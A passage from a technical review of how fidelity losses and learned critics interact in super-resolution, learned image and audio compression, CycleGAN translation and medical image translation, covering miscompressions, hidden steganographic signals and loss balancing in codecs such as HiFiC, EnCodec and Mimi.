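In the examples from Wu and colleagues, tuning with full-reference scorers alone produced over-smooth pictures, tuning with no-reference scorers alone produced invented detail, and tuning with a mixture avoided both problems. Scores from NIMA and VQ-R1, two no-reference scorers outside the reward, also improved for both models. In a later viewing test by another group, the tuned version of the larger model won 67.1% of its comparisons, and the untuned version won 60.2%.

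### A reference that is itself a model's output

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution*, used one of the model's own outputs as the reference for photographs with no known original. Their method does not change the model's weights. At each denoising step, it generates several candidates, usually ten, keeps the one with the best reward, and blends its coarse structure with that of similar candidates. The first round uses CLIPIQA as the reward. The resulting image becomes a pseudo-ground-truth, and later rounds can reward a low LPIPS distance from it.

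They compared four ways of scheduling the two rewards:

| Schedule in later rounds | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | CLIPIQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS only | 23.24 | 0.1976 | 0.7106 | 61.44 | 0.5190 |
| CLIPIQA minus LPIPS throughout | 23.73 | 0.2043 | 0.7539 | 60.68 | 0.5195 |
| Gradual shift from LPIPS to CLIPIQA | 23.73 | 0.2042 | 0.7368 | 60.26 | 0.5313 |
| LPIPS, then both, then CLIPIQA | 24.13 | 0.2089 | 0.7312 | 61.02 | 0.5075 |

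Zhang and colleagues describe the first row as reward hacking because it has the best LPIPS but the worst PSNR and CLIPIQA. The table only partly supports this. The same schedule also had the highest MUSIQ, and a higher MANIQA than the schedule they recommend. In addition, the LPIPS values in the table appear to measure distance from the true original, whereas the reward measured distance from the pseudo-ground-truth. If so, the outputs moved closer to the original in LPIPS but further from it in PSNR. Nobody compared the images by eye, so the experiment shows that the measures disagree, but not whether quality fell.

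The one-number example from the introduction shows the risk of such a reference. If the reference is off by *e*, the fidelity loss pulls towards *x\** + *e*, and the output settles at *x\** + *e* + *w*·*g*/(2*a*). Increasing the fidelity weight *a* shrinks the last term, which comes from the critic, but does not change *e*. Because the first round selects for CLIPIQA, *e* may already contain CLIPIQA's errors, which the fidelity term would then preserve. If each round's output became the next reference, the shifts could also add up.

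In practice they did not. Over ten rounds, PSNR rose slightly, from 24.05 to 24.18 decibels, and CLIPIQA barely moved, from 0.750 to 0.754. This is likely because the same frozen model still produced every candidate from the real small image.

The first-round scorer mattered more. Selecting by MUSIQ instead of CLIPIQA raised the MUSIQ score from 59.71 to 67.76 but lowered PSNR from 24.05 to 23.29. Even so, selection by CLIPIQA, MUSIQ or MANIQA beat the unguided model on PSNR, LPIPS and all three no-reference scores. CLIPIQA therefore helped in choosing among samples, although it had done harm as a training reward for Liu and colleagues. The models and methods differ, but the contrast fits Gao and colleagues' finding that light optimisation brings real gains before heavier optimisation leads to exploitation.

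### Showing the scorer the small image

A scorer that receives the low-resolution input can check the output against it without needing the original. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *RealSR-R1*, used Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, in this way. It receives the small image with several restorations and rates their quality, realism and consistency with the input. They also trained versions with ordinary scorers in its place, and kept the other rewards, for identifying the damage and the main objects. The results on OST-Val, a set of artificially degraded photographs, were:

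| Reward for the restored image | LPIPS (lower is better) | MANIQA | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.4481 | 0.6735 | 0.7859 |
| Full-reference scorers | 0.3672 | 0.6578 | 0.7633 |
| No-reference scorers | 0.4781 | 0.6869 | 0.8168 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the small image | 0.4117 | 0.6858 | 0.8086 |

Using Qwen2.5-VL as the reward produced most of the gain in the no-reference scores and also improved fidelity, even though no term compared the output with the original. Its access to the input may not fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL differs from the other scorers in many other ways. Twenty people compared the model tuned with Qwen2.5-VL with six other methods and chose it as best 30.7% of the time on real photographs and 43.6% on synthetic ones. They did not see the originals or the versions tuned with other rewards.

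Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, trained a scorer for this comparison. Annotators saw groups of four enlargements beside the small image and ranked them by whether they matched the input and looked plausible. Turning a blurry tiger into a cat, or a brick wall into smooth concrete, counted as an error. The resulting dataset, RefSR-18K, contains 18,796 ranked images. The trained scorer, also called RefReward-SR, agreed with the human rankings on 85.0% of pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The corresponding figures were 62.5% for LPIPS, 60.9% for MUSIQ and 54.0% for CLIPIQA. RefReward-SR also scores up to four crops separately to catch local damage, but this added only 1.4 percentage points.

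To tune a super-resolution model, Song and colleagues combined RefReward-SR with LPIPS distance from the original and with DeQA, a no-reference scorer. Each had a weight of 1.0, and the settings also list a KL penalty of 0.3. They then removed one reward at a time and tested on RealSR:

| Reward | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3376 | 68.70 | 0.6221 |
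| All three | 0.3202 | 71.70 | 0.7007 |
| Without LPIPS | 0.4026 | 74.55 | 0.7434 |
| Without DeQA | 0.2967 | 69.02 | 0.6153 |

Without LPIPS, the no-reference scores were the highest in the table, but the outputs were much further from the originals than before tuning. The broad content still matched the input, but the details drifted. Conditioning the reward on the small image was therefore not enough to limit invented detail. A viewer can tell from the small image that an animal is a tiger, but not where each hair or the edge of each stripe should be. RefReward-SR helped with a problem that LPIPS did not solve. Without RefReward-SR, example images had twisted structures and distorted objects, even though some no-reference scores rose.

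Fifteen volunteers compared the full version with four other models on 20 images, seeing the small image but not the original. The full version won 72.7% of its comparisons and the model tuned by Wu and colleagues won 67.1%, a modest lead for a test of this size. The volunteers did not rate the versions with a reward removed, so the evidence that LPIPS restrained false detail comes from measured distance and example images. Distance from the original also does not perfectly predict preference. Annotators for RefSR-18K preferred the enlargement to the original 12.8% of the time for one leading model and 14.2% for another.

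## False detail in image compression and image translation

A low fidelity loss does not guarantee that a picture shows the right things. The loss averages over the whole picture, so it can stay low when a few important pixels are wrong. A model may also lower the loss without doing the intended task. Learned image compression suffers mainly from the first problem, and CycleGAN, a system that translates one kind of image into another, is the best-known case of the second.

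An image codec has an encoder, which turns a picture into a short string of bits, and a decoder, which turns the bits back into a picture. In a learned codec, both are neural networks. Unlike a super-resolution network, the encoder receives the original picture, so it can select which details to keep. If the file is small, the decoder still has to fill in the rest.

### The HiFiC codec

Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, trained a codec called HiFiC on three terms:

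HiFiC loss = *λ* × rate + distortion + *β* × adversarial loss

The rate is the estimated number of bits in the file. The distortion is the fidelity loss, a weighted sum of squared pixel error and LPIPS. The adversarial loss is −log *D*, as in SRGAN, but HiFiC's discriminator receives the compressed representation along with the picture. In principle, it can therefore reject a realistic picture that doesn't match that representation. When Mentzer and colleagues withheld the representation from the discriminator, the outputs were less sharp.

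High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression (HiFiC) trains its codec on rate and distortion before adding the discriminator. Raising *β*, the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0.015 to 1.5 made the pictures more realistic but increased the distortion, as the perception-distortion bound predicts. HiFiC needs its fidelity loss, because training with the discriminator but no distortion term collapsed when the encoder was free to change. Squared error alone was not enough, since dropping only LPIPS left visible grid patterns.

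Fourteen people then made 4,876 comparisons on 20 photographs. They saw the original beside a compressed version, switched that version between two codecs, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. These comparisons therefore test fidelity, unlike the PIRM ratings. The table compares HiFiC with BPG, a conventional format, and with a learned codec trained on squared error. File sizes are in bits per pixel.

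| HiFiC file size | Other codec | Its file size | Viewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | BPG | 0.390 | About equal |
| 0.120 | Squared-error codec | 0.405 | About equal |
| 0.237 | BPG | 0.504 | HiFiC closer |
| 0.237 | Squared-error codec | About 0.40 | HiFiC closer |

HiFiC also beat a version trained without the discriminator, so the critic did help. But viewers were judging overall closeness to the original, and a codec can do well on that while getting a phone number wrong. Mentzer and colleagues themselves found two kinds of failure: very small text that looked as if it came from another script, and noise on small faces. They advise against using HiFiC for medical images or important documents. *Flux as a Codec* (2026), which describes a codec built on a much newer image generator, gives a similar warning about images used as evidence.

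### Two pictures from the same file

Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator*, let the receiver decide how much detail the decoder should invent. Their decoder takes *β* as an input, and the loss is:

*λ′* × rate + squared error / 100 + *β* × (adversarial loss + *C* × LPIPS)

During training, *β* varies at random between 0 and 5.12. The encoder never receives it, so the same bits must work for every setting. At *β* = 0 the decoder produces a blurry picture with pixel values close to the original's, and at 2.56, the highest recommended setting, it produces a sharp one. In one example, both pictures come from the same 2,345-byte file, and the sharp one's PSNR is 1.1 decibels lower.

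In their tests, high realism lowered PSNR by about 1 to 1.5 decibels, which means 26% to 41% more squared error. Perfect realism can require up to twice the squared error. They measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of outputs with those of real images. At the sharp setting, their codec matched or beat HiFiC on FID with a PSNR about 1 decibel higher, so some of HiFiC's error was avoidable. Lettering on an aeroplane that was illegible in HiFiC's output was legible in theirs at a similar file size.

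The receiver can also compare settings as a rough check for false detail. If a sharp number blurs at *β* = 0, the decoder probably added the sharpness. The blurry picture may still be wrong, because neither setting can recover what the encoder discarded. Agustsson and colleagues tested the codec with PSNR and FID, which don't measure whether people make fewer mistakes when they compare the two pictures.

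### Wrong digits in accurate pictures

A wrong digit barely changes an image's mean squared error. Suppose a one-megapixel photograph has a PSNR of 30 decibels after compression, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 65. Turning an 8 into a 6 in small print might change 12 pixels by 200 grey levels each. This adds 12 × 200² / 1,000,000 = 0.48 to the mean squared error and lowers PSNR by 0.03 decibels. The encoder can usually reduce its loss more by using the bits needed to correct the digit on a large patch of grass instead.

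A discriminator makes a wrong digit in a decompressed image harder to spot. If the compressed bits leave 8 and 6 equally likely, minimising squared error produces a visibly illegible blend of the two. A discriminator penalises the blend but accepts either digit, even if it is the wrong one.

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, show a photograph in which HiFiC changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits were crisp, and a text-recognition program also read the wrong number. A JPEG file of the same size made the number hard to read, so a viewer could at least tell that detail had been lost. Hofer and Böhme call an error a miscompression if a person would describe the detail differently after compression. They inspected 552 images and found miscompressions with all five codecs they tried. Brake lights went dark, people vanished from a park, and a green arrow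 on a traffic light became a plain green disc, which means drivers may go in any direction. Each of these changes fitted inside a crop of less than 1% of the image.

The same two researchers later measured how common such errors are. For *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression* (Hofer and Böhme, 2025), three trained annotators spent ten months comparing compressed images with their originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions. The table gives the share of images with at least one miscompression, at a low and a high quality setting.

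| Codec | Fidelity loss and critic in training | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Squared error | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior | MS-SSIM, a formula that compares local structure | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| STF | Squared error | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| CDC | Squared error and LPIPS | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| HiFiC | Squared error, LPIPS and discriminator | 69.2% | 23.9% |

JPEG AI, a learned codec that became an international standard in 2025, had errors in 64.5% and 16.5% of images.

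HiFiC has the worst figure at low quality, but this doesn't show that its discriminator was the cause. The target sizes were 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel, while the HiFiC models are designed for 0.14 and 0.45. Hofer and Böhme found that file size explains much of the difference between codecs. STF, which had no critic, did slightly worse than HiFiC at high quality. Averaging alone can fade a colour or erase a distant person, which changes a picture's meaning just as an invented detail does. Comparing HiFiC with and without its discriminator would be more informative, but the dataset doesn't include that comparison.

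The percentages are also higher than they would be for ordinary photo albums, because Hofer and Böhme left out images without people, text, vehicles, buildings or similar content. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate. The main result holds despite both problems, with errors in about half of the images at low quality and about a fifth at high quality. The errors were small. For HiFiC at low quality, the average marked box was 43 pixels on a side, or about 0.05% of a 2,304 by 1,536 pixel image.

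Viewers can mistake these errors for deliberate editing. In *When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026), 115 students compared originals with altered versions, without being told about learned compression. On a six-point scale, they rated miscompressed images about one point more likely to cause misunderstandings than other versions of similar scenes. They were also about one point more inclined to attribute the differences to deliberate editing. JPEG artifacts had the opposite effect on both ratings. The researchers picked the examples by hand, so the study measures how people react to miscompressions, not how often they occur. The paper also summarises earlier work on faces, in which codecs tended to make African-American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features. An average over all pixels or all faces could easily miss such a bias.

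*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) reports that at still smaller file sizes, below the usual range of codecs, objects deform, important things disappear and the meaning of the scene changes abruptly. In theory the deformation is avoidable, because even with no bits an ideal decoder could produce a perfectly realistic photograph, though of a different scene.

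### The photograph hidden in the map

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. One network turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs, while two discriminators score how real the results look. Training also includes a cycle-consistency loss, which is intended to make the translations keep the content of the input. It translates each image to the other kind and back, then penalizes pixel-by-pixel differences from the original.

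This is a fidelity loss, but it applies only to the final photograph. No term compares the intermediate map with the correct map.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When the model translated photographs into maps and back, the results were nearly identical to the originals, although a map leaves out roof colours and individual trees and so should not allow a perfect reconstruction. In one case, the model exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that was plain grey in the map.

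The missing detail was in the map after all, as a faint, fine-grained signal. Chu and colleagues showed this in several ways:

- They boosted local contrast in the generated maps, which revealed texture in areas that had looked empty. Real maps did not have this extra signal.
- They added random noise to the maps. Noise of only 3 levels out of 256 was enough to change the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect.
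- They pasted a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both faint changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph had both trees.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) compares the signal to a full-resolution blueprint of the photograph, and a map has ample room to hold one. If each of a pixel's three colour values can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the pixel can carry 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.75 bits. HiFiC's medium setting stores a convincing photograph in 0.237 bits per pixel, a twentieth of that.

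The discriminator should have rejected maps with a hidden signal, since real maps have none, but it failed to detect the signal. The fidelity loss rewarded the hiding, and the two translation networks adapted to each other. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. A heavier cycle-consistency loss would only have increased the reward for hiding information.

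### Making the hidden signal useless

Later work tried to destroy the signal before the image was translated back. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added faint random noise to the translated image before passing it to the second network. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the reconstruction. One test turned pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another in the same pose. The correct outputs were known but not used in training.

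| Training method | Squared error against the correct image | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With guess discriminator | 23.6 | 2.4 |

The added noise cut the translation error by about a third, so preventing the cheat also improved the translation. In another test, which turned video-game scenes into colour-coded maps of roads, cars and buildings, ordinary CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. Bashkirova and colleagues exposed the hidden information by replacing every colour in the map with the nearest official one, which removes faint signals, and then reconstructing the scene. By this check, the guess discriminator reduced the hiding, but the network still tended to hide road markings. Bashkirova and colleagues also got better images when they lowered the weight on the cycle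 loss for the more detailed kind of image, which suggests that the loss itself was causing the problem.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, found this problem in microscopy. They used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images, which would train a program to find nuclei. In one case the image showed only one nucleus, yet the second network, which turns images back into drawings, recovered the whole drawing almost perfectly. The discriminator had no basis for rejecting the image, because an image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many.

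As a remedy, they removed the finest half of the image's spatial frequencies before the return trip. On real microscope images, the program's F1 score, which accounts for both missed nuclei and false detections, was 5.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary CycleGAN. The generated images still didn't always match the input drawings, so Utz and colleagues trained the program on the recovered drawings, which did match the images once the filter was in place. The filter works only if the hidden signal is fine-grained, and a network might learn to hide information in coarser patterns.

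### Tumours added and removed

In medicine, training with a discriminator can change a diagnosis. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to turn one type of brain scan, Flair, into another, T1. They used simulated scans, half with tumours and half without. They varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training scans from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and at each step trained one network with each of three losses, 33 in all. A separate classifier, which was right about 80% of the time, judged whether the translated test scans had tumours.

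| Loss | Training scans | What happened as the tumour share changed |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unmatched; only the T1 share varied | The classifier found tumours in more of the translations as the share rose |
| Discriminator that sees both scans | Matched pairs | Classifications were steadier, but pixel error varied |
| Pixel error only | Matched pairs | Little change, except for large errors on tumours after training with none |

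When the T1 training scans contained no tumours, CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' images, and when all of them contained tumours, it added tumours to healthy patients' images. In the first case, a tumour was good evidence that a T1 scan was fake, so the discriminator's score was accurate for the training set but wrong for the patient. The cycle-consistency loss should have preserved the tumour, but a network can satisfy that loss with hidden information, as in the map experiment. Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test for it.

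The classifier missed some of the damage. In some examples it gave the right answer for all 33 networks, even though the networks trained with a discriminator visibly shrank or enlarged the tumour depending on the share of tumour images in their training data. Training with pixel error was the least affected by that share. Even when trained only on tumour images, the pixel-error network could translate healthy scans, probably because every scan with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

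The comparison slightly favours pixel error, because CycleGAN was trained on mismatched training sets while the other two losses had matched pairs. Cohen and colleagues also did not test pixel error and a discriminator together, which is the combination that HiFiC and most super-resolution networks use. Their results do support the narrower claim that a fidelity loss on the translated scan itself preserves a tumour much better than a loss on the round trip. A tumour covers many more pixels than a printed digit, so removing one raises pixel error substantially.

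### Strengthening a weak fidelity loss

A wrong digit in HiFiC and a missing nucleus in CycleGAN need different fixes. CycleGAN's loss could be close to zero even when the translation was wrong, so developers had to change what the loss measured. In a codec like HiFiC, a wrong digit does raise the loss, but far too little, and giving that part of the image more weight could correct it.

In the earlier example, multiplying the squared error by 100 wherever there is text would raise the digit's contribution from 0.48 to 48, nearly as much as the error of the entire photograph. The encoder would then reduce its weighted error by giving the digit more bits and other areas fewer. Agustsson and colleagues describe a similar codec that uses face and edge detectors to decide which losses apply where, and it improved perceptual quality. Hofer and Böhme point to another that preserves text in screenshots,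 and want to see the approach tested on natural photographs. They also suggest using a feature of JPEG AI that gives chosen regions more bits. It is still unknown whether any of these methods prevents miscompressions in photographs, so the best evidence is for using larger files, which cut the share of affected images from about a half to a fifth.

A general-purpose loss may miss details that specialists know are important. *HiFiC-G* (2026) adapts HiFiC to genomic data that record which parts of a chromosome touch each other. It replaces the usual distortion measure with one designed for the structures that biologists look for, and proposes judging the codec by whether standard analyses give the same results before and after compression.

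An encoder can also check for false detail, because it still has the original image. It could decode the file before sending it, compare text or faces with the original, and add bits where they differ. Hofer and Böhme proposed such a detector in 2024 and tried a crude version by asking ChatGPT to describe crops before and after compression. ChatGPT no longer mentioned the cross on a church tower after compression removed it, but it gave the same description of a watch whose display had gone dark. Hofer and Böhme expect specialised tools such as text recognition to do better. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts Dataset* (Tsereh, Kovalev and colleagues, 2026) provides material for building detectors, including the location of each suspected artifact and the votes of human viewers.

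Checks are much weaker when the original image is missing. In medical image restoration, for example, a program can compare its output only with the scanner's incomplete measurements. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately generates restored scans with false anatomy. Overlap with the correct tissue outlines fell by 50% within the altered regions, but some of the false scans still agreed closely with the measurements.

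## Audio codecs trained with and without a reconstruction loss

HiFiC's training collapsed without a distortion term, which suggests that a codec needs a fidelity loss. In 2024, the developers of Mimi, an audio codec, removed its reconstruction loss, the main term that compared the decoded sound with the original, and listeners then rated the output much closer to the original. This seems to contradict the HiFiC result, but Mimi kept a second loss that made the same comparison in a different way.

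A learned audio codec has the same parts as a learned image codec. The encoder turns a waveform into a short sequence of vectors, the quantiser replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and the decoder turns those entries back into sound. The file stores only the entries' positions in the codebooks. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes a codec that turns 24,000 audio samples per second into 75 vectors. At 6,000 bits per second, each vector gets 80 bits, and a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries. SoundStream uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each. The first approximates the vector, and each later one encodes the remaining error.

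### SoundStream's three losses

SoundStream trains all three parts together on a weighted sum:

SoundStream loss = spectral reconstruction + 100 × feature matching + adversarial loss

The reconstruction loss compares mel spectrograms of the output and the original at six window lengths, from 64 to 2,048 samples. Short windows show when a sound occurs, and long ones separate its pitches. The loss adds up differences in both energy and the logarithm of energy, so quiet sounds count too.

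The adversarial loss comes from four discriminators. Three receive the waveform at different resolutions, and the fourth receives a spectrogram that includes phase. Each contributes max(0, 1 − *D*), where *D* is its score for the codec's output, so raising a score above 1 does not reduce the loss further.

The feature-matching loss is the average absolute difference between the discriminators' inner-layer values for the original audio and for the output. It resembles SRGAN's feature error, except that SRGAN's recognition network stays fixed while the discriminators keep learning. Zeghidour and colleagues class both feature matching and the reconstruction loss as terms that promote fidelity. The feature-matching loss is averaged over time while the reconstruction loss is summed, so feature matching's weight of 100 doesn't make it a hundred times as important.

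Mel spectrograms discard phase, so the reconstruction loss barely penalizes phase errors. In *FlowDec*, Welker, Le and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they removed the discriminators and feature matching from DAC, a leading codec, and kept its spectrogram losses. The output sounded unnatural, and its SI-SDR was around −30 decibels, especially on music. They added a loss with finer detail at low frequencies, which the codec had modelled badly, and a waveform loss to correct the phase.

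However, wrong phase is not always audible. *APCodec* (Ai, Jiang et al., 2024) reports phase errors of about 1.8 radians in three codecs that do not model phase explicitly, including DAC. If the measure is a root mean square, as its description suggests, random phases would give an error of π/√3, or about 1.81. Yet listeners rated DAC about as highly as APCodec, which has explicit phase losses. The phase relations between neighbouring frequencies and moments were more accurate than chance, and these relations may matter more to listeners. Discriminators that receive phase can penalise unnatural relations, so the critic may constrain phase where the fidelity loss does not, even if it doesn't restore the original phase.

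### Balancing the gradients

Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, trained a codec called EnCodec on similar losses plus the absolute error in the waveform. They also changed what the weights mean. Their loss balancer replaces the gradient of each loss with:

balanced gradient = *R* × (*λ* / sum of all *λ*) × *g* / (average length of *g*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's output, *λ* is the loss's weight, and *R* is a constant set to 1. The average covers roughly the last thousand training batches. Each weight therefore sets its loss's share of the total gradient, regardless of the loss's scale.

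Suppose the reconstruction gradient has an average length of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and the adversarial gradient has an average length of 50 and a weight of 3. The table shows how strongly each gradient pushes on the output before and after the adversarial loss becomes ten times steeper.

| Method | Reconstruction push | Adversarial push | Reconstruction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.5 | 150 | 0.3% |
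| Plain weights, steeper adversarial loss | 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.03% |
| Balancer | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Balancer, steeper adversarial loss | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

The last row holds only after the average has adjusted to the change in gradient length. A single batch with a gradient ten times the usual length would still produce a push almost ten times as large.

EnCodec's loss weights at 24 kHz are 0.1 for the waveform, 1 for the spectrogram, and 3 each for the adversarial and feature-matching losses. The two reconstruction losses therefore contribute about 15% of the sum of the gradient lengths, and the two losses that use the discriminators contribute about 85%. These shares don't account for direction, and the gradients may reinforce or oppose each other.

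VQGAN, an image model that Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer introduced in 2020, uses a simpler rule. It multiplies the adversarial loss by an adaptive weight:

adaptive weight = length of reconstruction gradient / (length of adversarial gradient + a tiny constant)

VQGAN measures both gradients at the decoder's last layer. In the example above, the adversarial loss would get a weight of 0.5/50 = 0.01, which makes the two gradients equal in size. If the reconstruction gradient shrinks during training, the weighted adversarial gradient shrinks with it. EnCodec's balancer instead rescales each loss's gradient separately, so a loss that is nearly minimized still contributes its full share of the total gradient.

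Neither rule accounts for whether the critic is right, and the balancer can even remove a safeguard. In the one-number example from the introduction, the pull of the squared error grew with distance until it matched the critic's push, and the output stopped moving. The balancer divides the fidelity gradient by its average length. A lasting drift raises that average, which cancels the growth in the pull. If the critic has 75% of the gradient and its error never changes, its push is stronger than the pull at every distance, and the output drifts without limit. If the critic has only 25%, the output returns to the correct value.

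A real codec is a less extreme case because its discriminators change during training and its output has many dimensions. But a critic that wrongly rewarded a buzz would still keep its 75% share of the gradient. The mistake would not show in the gradient lengths, so detecting it would still require an independent judge.

### What EnCodec's tests measured

In the EnCodec paper, Défossez and colleagues trained versions on music with many combinations of weights, each with and without the balancer. They scored the results with SI-SNR, which is essentially SI-SDR under another name, and ViSQOL, a formula that compares spectrograms of the output and the original to predict a listener rating. Some of the results were:

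| Weights: waveform, spectrogram, adversarial, feature | SI-SNR with balancer (dB) | SI-SNR without (dB) | ViSQOL with balancer | ViSQOL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10.32 | 6.16 | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 9.93 | 1.72 | 4.17 | 3.52 |
| 1, 2, 100, 1 | 8.41 | −35.83 | 4.05 | 2.82 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10.53 | 8.16 | 3.65 | 4.00 |

The balancer made the outcome much less sensitive to the loss weights. In the third row, the adversarial loss supplied 96% of the gradient and the two reconstruction losses only 3%, yet the output stayed fairly close to the original. Without the balancer, the same weights produced output that no longer matched the original waveform. But when the waveform error had a weight of 10, the balancer lowered ViSQOL in all three settings with moderate adversarial weights.

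The sweep shows that balancing makes training more stable. Both scores compare the output with the original, and Défossez and colleagues report no listening scores for these versions, so the sweep can't show which version sounded best or whether any exploited the discriminators.

A second experiment, which did include listeners, shows how much the metrics can miss. Défossez and colleagues changed only the discriminators:

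| Discriminators | SI-SNR (dB) | ViSQOL | Listening score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, rearranged by several periods | 7.35 | 4.24 | 60.7 |
| Waveform and one spectrogram | 5.99 | 4.22 | 62.9 |
| Spectrograms at several scales | 6.67 | 4.35 | 77.5 |
| Spectrograms at several scales and waveform by periods | 6.55 | 4.34 | 79.0 |

The listening scores differed by 18 points, while ViSQOL varied by only 0.13. The version with the best SI-SNR had the lowest listening score. With the same reconstruction losses, the critic's design greatly affected how people rated the audio.

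### Mimi without its reconstruction loss

In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) built the audio codec Mimi for a spoken-dialogue system that receives and produces speech as codebook entries. Mimi uses 12.5 frames per second and represents each frame with one entry from each of eight codebooks. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, so it takes 11 bits to specify an entry, 88 bits for a frame and 1,100 bits for a second of speech.

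The developers trained one version with EnCodec's mix of reconstruction and adversarial losses, and another with only the adversarial and feature-matching losses. They call the second method adversarial-only training and note that others had tried it for restoring missing high frequencies in audio. It sharply lowered scores on standard metrics, but the developers thought the audio sounded much better than you would expect from those scores.

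To check, they ran a MUSHRA test, in which people rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 and can compare them with the original. Twenty listeners each rated 30 ten-second samples for similarity to the original. The table also includes MOSNet, a neural network that predicts quality without the original, and two versions of an earlier codec.

| Codec | Bits per second | ViSQOL | MOSNet | MUSHRA |
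|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | – | – | 3.08 | 90.6 |
| Mimi with reconstruction loss | 1,100 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 58.8 |
| Mimi without reconstruction loss | 1,100 | 1.84 | 3.10 | 81.0 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1,500 | 1.53 | 2.67 | 45.1 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4,000 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 74.3 |

Removing the reconstruction loss closed about 70% of the gap in listening scores between Mimi and the original recordings. Despite a much lower ViSQOL score, the new version also beat SpeechTokenizer, which used nearly four times the bitrate. The size of the gain is less certain, because what looks like the same Mimi with reconstruction loss scored 64.0 instead of 58.8 in another listening comparison in the same paper. The higher score would reduce the gain from 22 points to 17.

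The raters judged similarity to the original, so the gain was not only in realism. A codec that produced natural-sounding speech in the wrong voice should have scored badly. In this respect the test resembles the HiFiC viewing test more than the PIRM ratings. But listeners can overlook small errors, so a high similarity rating doesn't guarantee that the codec preserved every consonant.

Mimi's result therefore doesn't look like reward exploitation. Its score on ViSQOL, a metric not used in training, fell, but human judges, who are more reliable, preferred the version without the reconstruction loss. ViSQOL also gave the older version an advantage, because that version's reconstruction loss compared spectrograms much as ViSQOL does.

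### Was the fidelity loss harmful?

The reconstruction loss, at the weight used, almost certainly made Mimi sound worse, but this does not show that Mimi would have been better without any fidelity loss.

Feature matching still compared each output with its own original. If Mimi had turned one sentence into another in a perfectly natural voice, the adversarial loss might have been low, but the discriminators' inner layers would have produced different values for the two recordings. The feature-matching loss is zero when the recordings are identical, and any audible difference that changes those layers' values raises it.

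This anchor is weaker than a fixed comparison in some respects. The discriminators learn to tell real audio from decoded audio, so their layers may discard a feature that listeners care about. The layers also change during training.

Feature matching may also be a better anchor in some ways. The exact energy of a hissing "s" varies randomly from moment to moment, and Mimi has too few bits to record the variation. An absolute-error loss on the spectrogram pushes the codec towards the median energy, which smooths the hiss. A discriminator's features may respond more to the texture of the hiss than to its exact values, much as AESOP's loss ignores unpredictable image texture. This would explain why listeners heard more similarity while ViSQOL measured less, but the Mimi experiment did not test it directly.

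Both versions of Mimi were also trained with another loss, which pushed the first codebook to match features that WavLM, a speech model, computed from the original recording. This loss encourages the encoder to keep information about what the speaker said, though it doesn't measure the quality of the decoded audio. HiFiC had neither feature matching nor this extra loss, which may be why its training collapsed without a distortion term while Mimi's did not. Training super-resolution models with an adversarial loss alone has also failed.

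Mimi's discriminator was trained alongside the codec, so Mimi's result provides no evidence that a codec could safely drop its reconstruction loss when the critic is fixed.

Finally, Mimi's bitrate was very low. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate takes 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as many. Many different recordings must share the same 88 bits per frame, so a loss that favours their average does a lot of damage. The problem should shrink as the bitrate rises. In the EnCodec listening tests, which used reconstruction losses throughout, clean speech scored:

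| Bits per second | EnCodec score | Gap to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
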